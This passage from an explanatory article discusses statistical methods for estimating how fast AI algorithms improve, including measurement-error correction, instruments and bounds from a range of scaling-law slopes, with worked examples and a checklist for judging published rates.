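A measurement-error model treats true compute as unknown and each record as a noisy reading of it. Suppose the recorded compute of models from the same date has a standard deviation of 1.5 in natural log units, and a regression gives a slope of 0.040. If every record is accurate to within 3× with 90% confidence, the errors have a standard deviation of ln 3/1.645, or 0.67. Their variance is 0.45, out of a recorded variance of 2.25, which leaves 1.80 for real differences between models. Then

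corrected slope = 0.040 × 2.25/1.80 = 0.050

In the simplified model of the standard regression, this lowers the rate from 4.9× to 2.7× a year.

The correction works well here because the records are accurate. If they were accurate only to within 10×, the error variance would be 1.96, leaving 0.29 for real differences. The corrected slope would be 0.31, which is implausibly high and would change a lot with a small change in the assumed error. The method also assumes that errors are independent, so it can't correct a mistake that affects every record from one developer.

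Another remedy is to give each developer its own quality term in the regression. This removes the effect of permanent differences, such as one company always needing half as much compute as its rivals, but not the effect of advantages that change over time, which a company may well gain just as it buys more chips. It also makes the effects of compute and time harder to separate, because the regression now compares each developer's models mainly with the same developer's other models, whose compute and dates usually rise together. These comparisons also leave less variation in compute, so errors in the records flatten the slope more.

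Taking the slope from a controlled experiment is more promising. If β is known, a researcher can move compute to the left-hand side of the simplified equation:

ln L + β ln C = constant − τY − βε

Here ε is a developer's hidden advantage, which Whitfill defines as unrelated to the date. Regressing the left-hand side on the date therefore gives the right time trend on average, even if developers with better methods choose more or less compute. This removes both the selection bias in Whitfill's theorem and the difficulty of separating compute from the date.

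The estimate then depends on β, which has to come from the same kind of scaling law, a similar test and a similar range of compute. If newer recipes scale differently from older ones, no single value is right. A researcher can allow for some of this by giving β a probability distribution centred on the experimental value instead of fixing it.

Whitfill also suggests using an instrument, which is something that affects how much compute developers use but is otherwise unrelated to the quality of their methods. Suppose a funder holds a lottery that gives half of the applicants ten times as much compute as the other half. Winning is random, so the winners' methods are no better on average than the losers'. If the winners' models have 11% lower loss, the slope is −ln 0.89/ln 10, or about 0.05.

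Good natural instruments are hard to find, and Whitfill doesn't name a candidate. Restrictions on chip exports reduce some developers' access to compute, but they also give those developers a strong reason to look for more efficient methods. A delayed chip delivery has a similar problem if researchers spend the delay improving their training recipe. A lottery for compute would be a cleaner instrument but would cover only the small training runs that a funder can afford.

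Researchers can test any of these methods on simulated data. They generate datasets with a known rate of progress, add realistic faults, and check whether the method recovers that rate. The faults could include wrong compute records, better methods at some developers, and several models from each paper. If the method's 95% intervals contain the true rate in only 60 of 100 simulated datasets, the published interval is too narrow. The test covers only the faults that researchers think to include. Whitfill's simulation included only selection bias, and adding the other faults would take little more than a few days' work.

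### A bound from a range of slopes

Ho and colleagues pooled the results of several equations, but this still requires choosing the equations and how to weight them. Researchers could avoid choosing weights by reporting the lowest and highest rates that reasonable assumptions allow.

In the simplified model, let s be the yearly fall in log loss and g the yearly growth of log compute. Both come from the records. Since s is βg + τ, the rate of progress in log units is

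τ/β = s/β − g

In the running example, compute grows fourfold, so g is 1.386, and s is 0.119. Jared Kaplan and colleagues ran experiments with fixed methods and found a slope of about 0.048, so a range from 0.04 to 0.06 seems plausible.

| Assumed slope | s/β − g | Factor per year | Gain after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.60 | 4.9× | about 2,900× |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 2.7× | about 150× |
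| 0.06 | 0.60 | 1.8× | about 20× |

If the slope is between 0.04 and 0.06, the rate is between 1.8× and 4.9× a year. Unlike a confidence interval, this range doesn't show which values inside it are more likely. Readers who prefer a different range of slopes can quickly recalculate the bounds.

Uncertainty about compute growth widens the bound less. If compute grew between 3.5× and 5× a year, the combined bound is 1.5× to 5.6×. Neither bound allows for errors in the losses or in the form of the equation.

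The range of slopes should exclude the 0.37 that Whitfill cites, because it comes from a law with a loss floor and doesn't belong in this equation. Including it would put the lower bound at 0.35×, which would mean that methods got almost three times worse each year.

### Questions to ask about a published rate

1. What did the researchers hold fixed? A rate for loss on Wikipedia text may not apply to programming ability, and developers may have trained specifically for a popular benchmark.
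2. Does the rate refer to operations, time or money? Faster software and cheaper chips can lower the last two without any algorithmic progress.
3. Which compute did they count? Leaving out reinforcement learning, synthetic data or a teacher model can make a new model look several times more efficient than it is.
4. Where did the compute figures come from, and how wrong could they be? Figures inferred from benchmark scores should not be in the sample at all.
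5. What slope did they use to convert better performance into compute? In the example above, lowering it by 20% raises the rate from 2.7× to 4.9× a year.
6. Does the rate change much without one developer, one unusual model or the first year of data? Estimates from short periods are especially fragile.
7. How large were the training runs? A rate measured at 10¹⁸ FLOP is weak evidence about runs of 10²⁵ FLOP.
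8. Does the interval cover different equations and errors in the records, or only random variation in the sample? An interval of the second kind is usually much too narrow.
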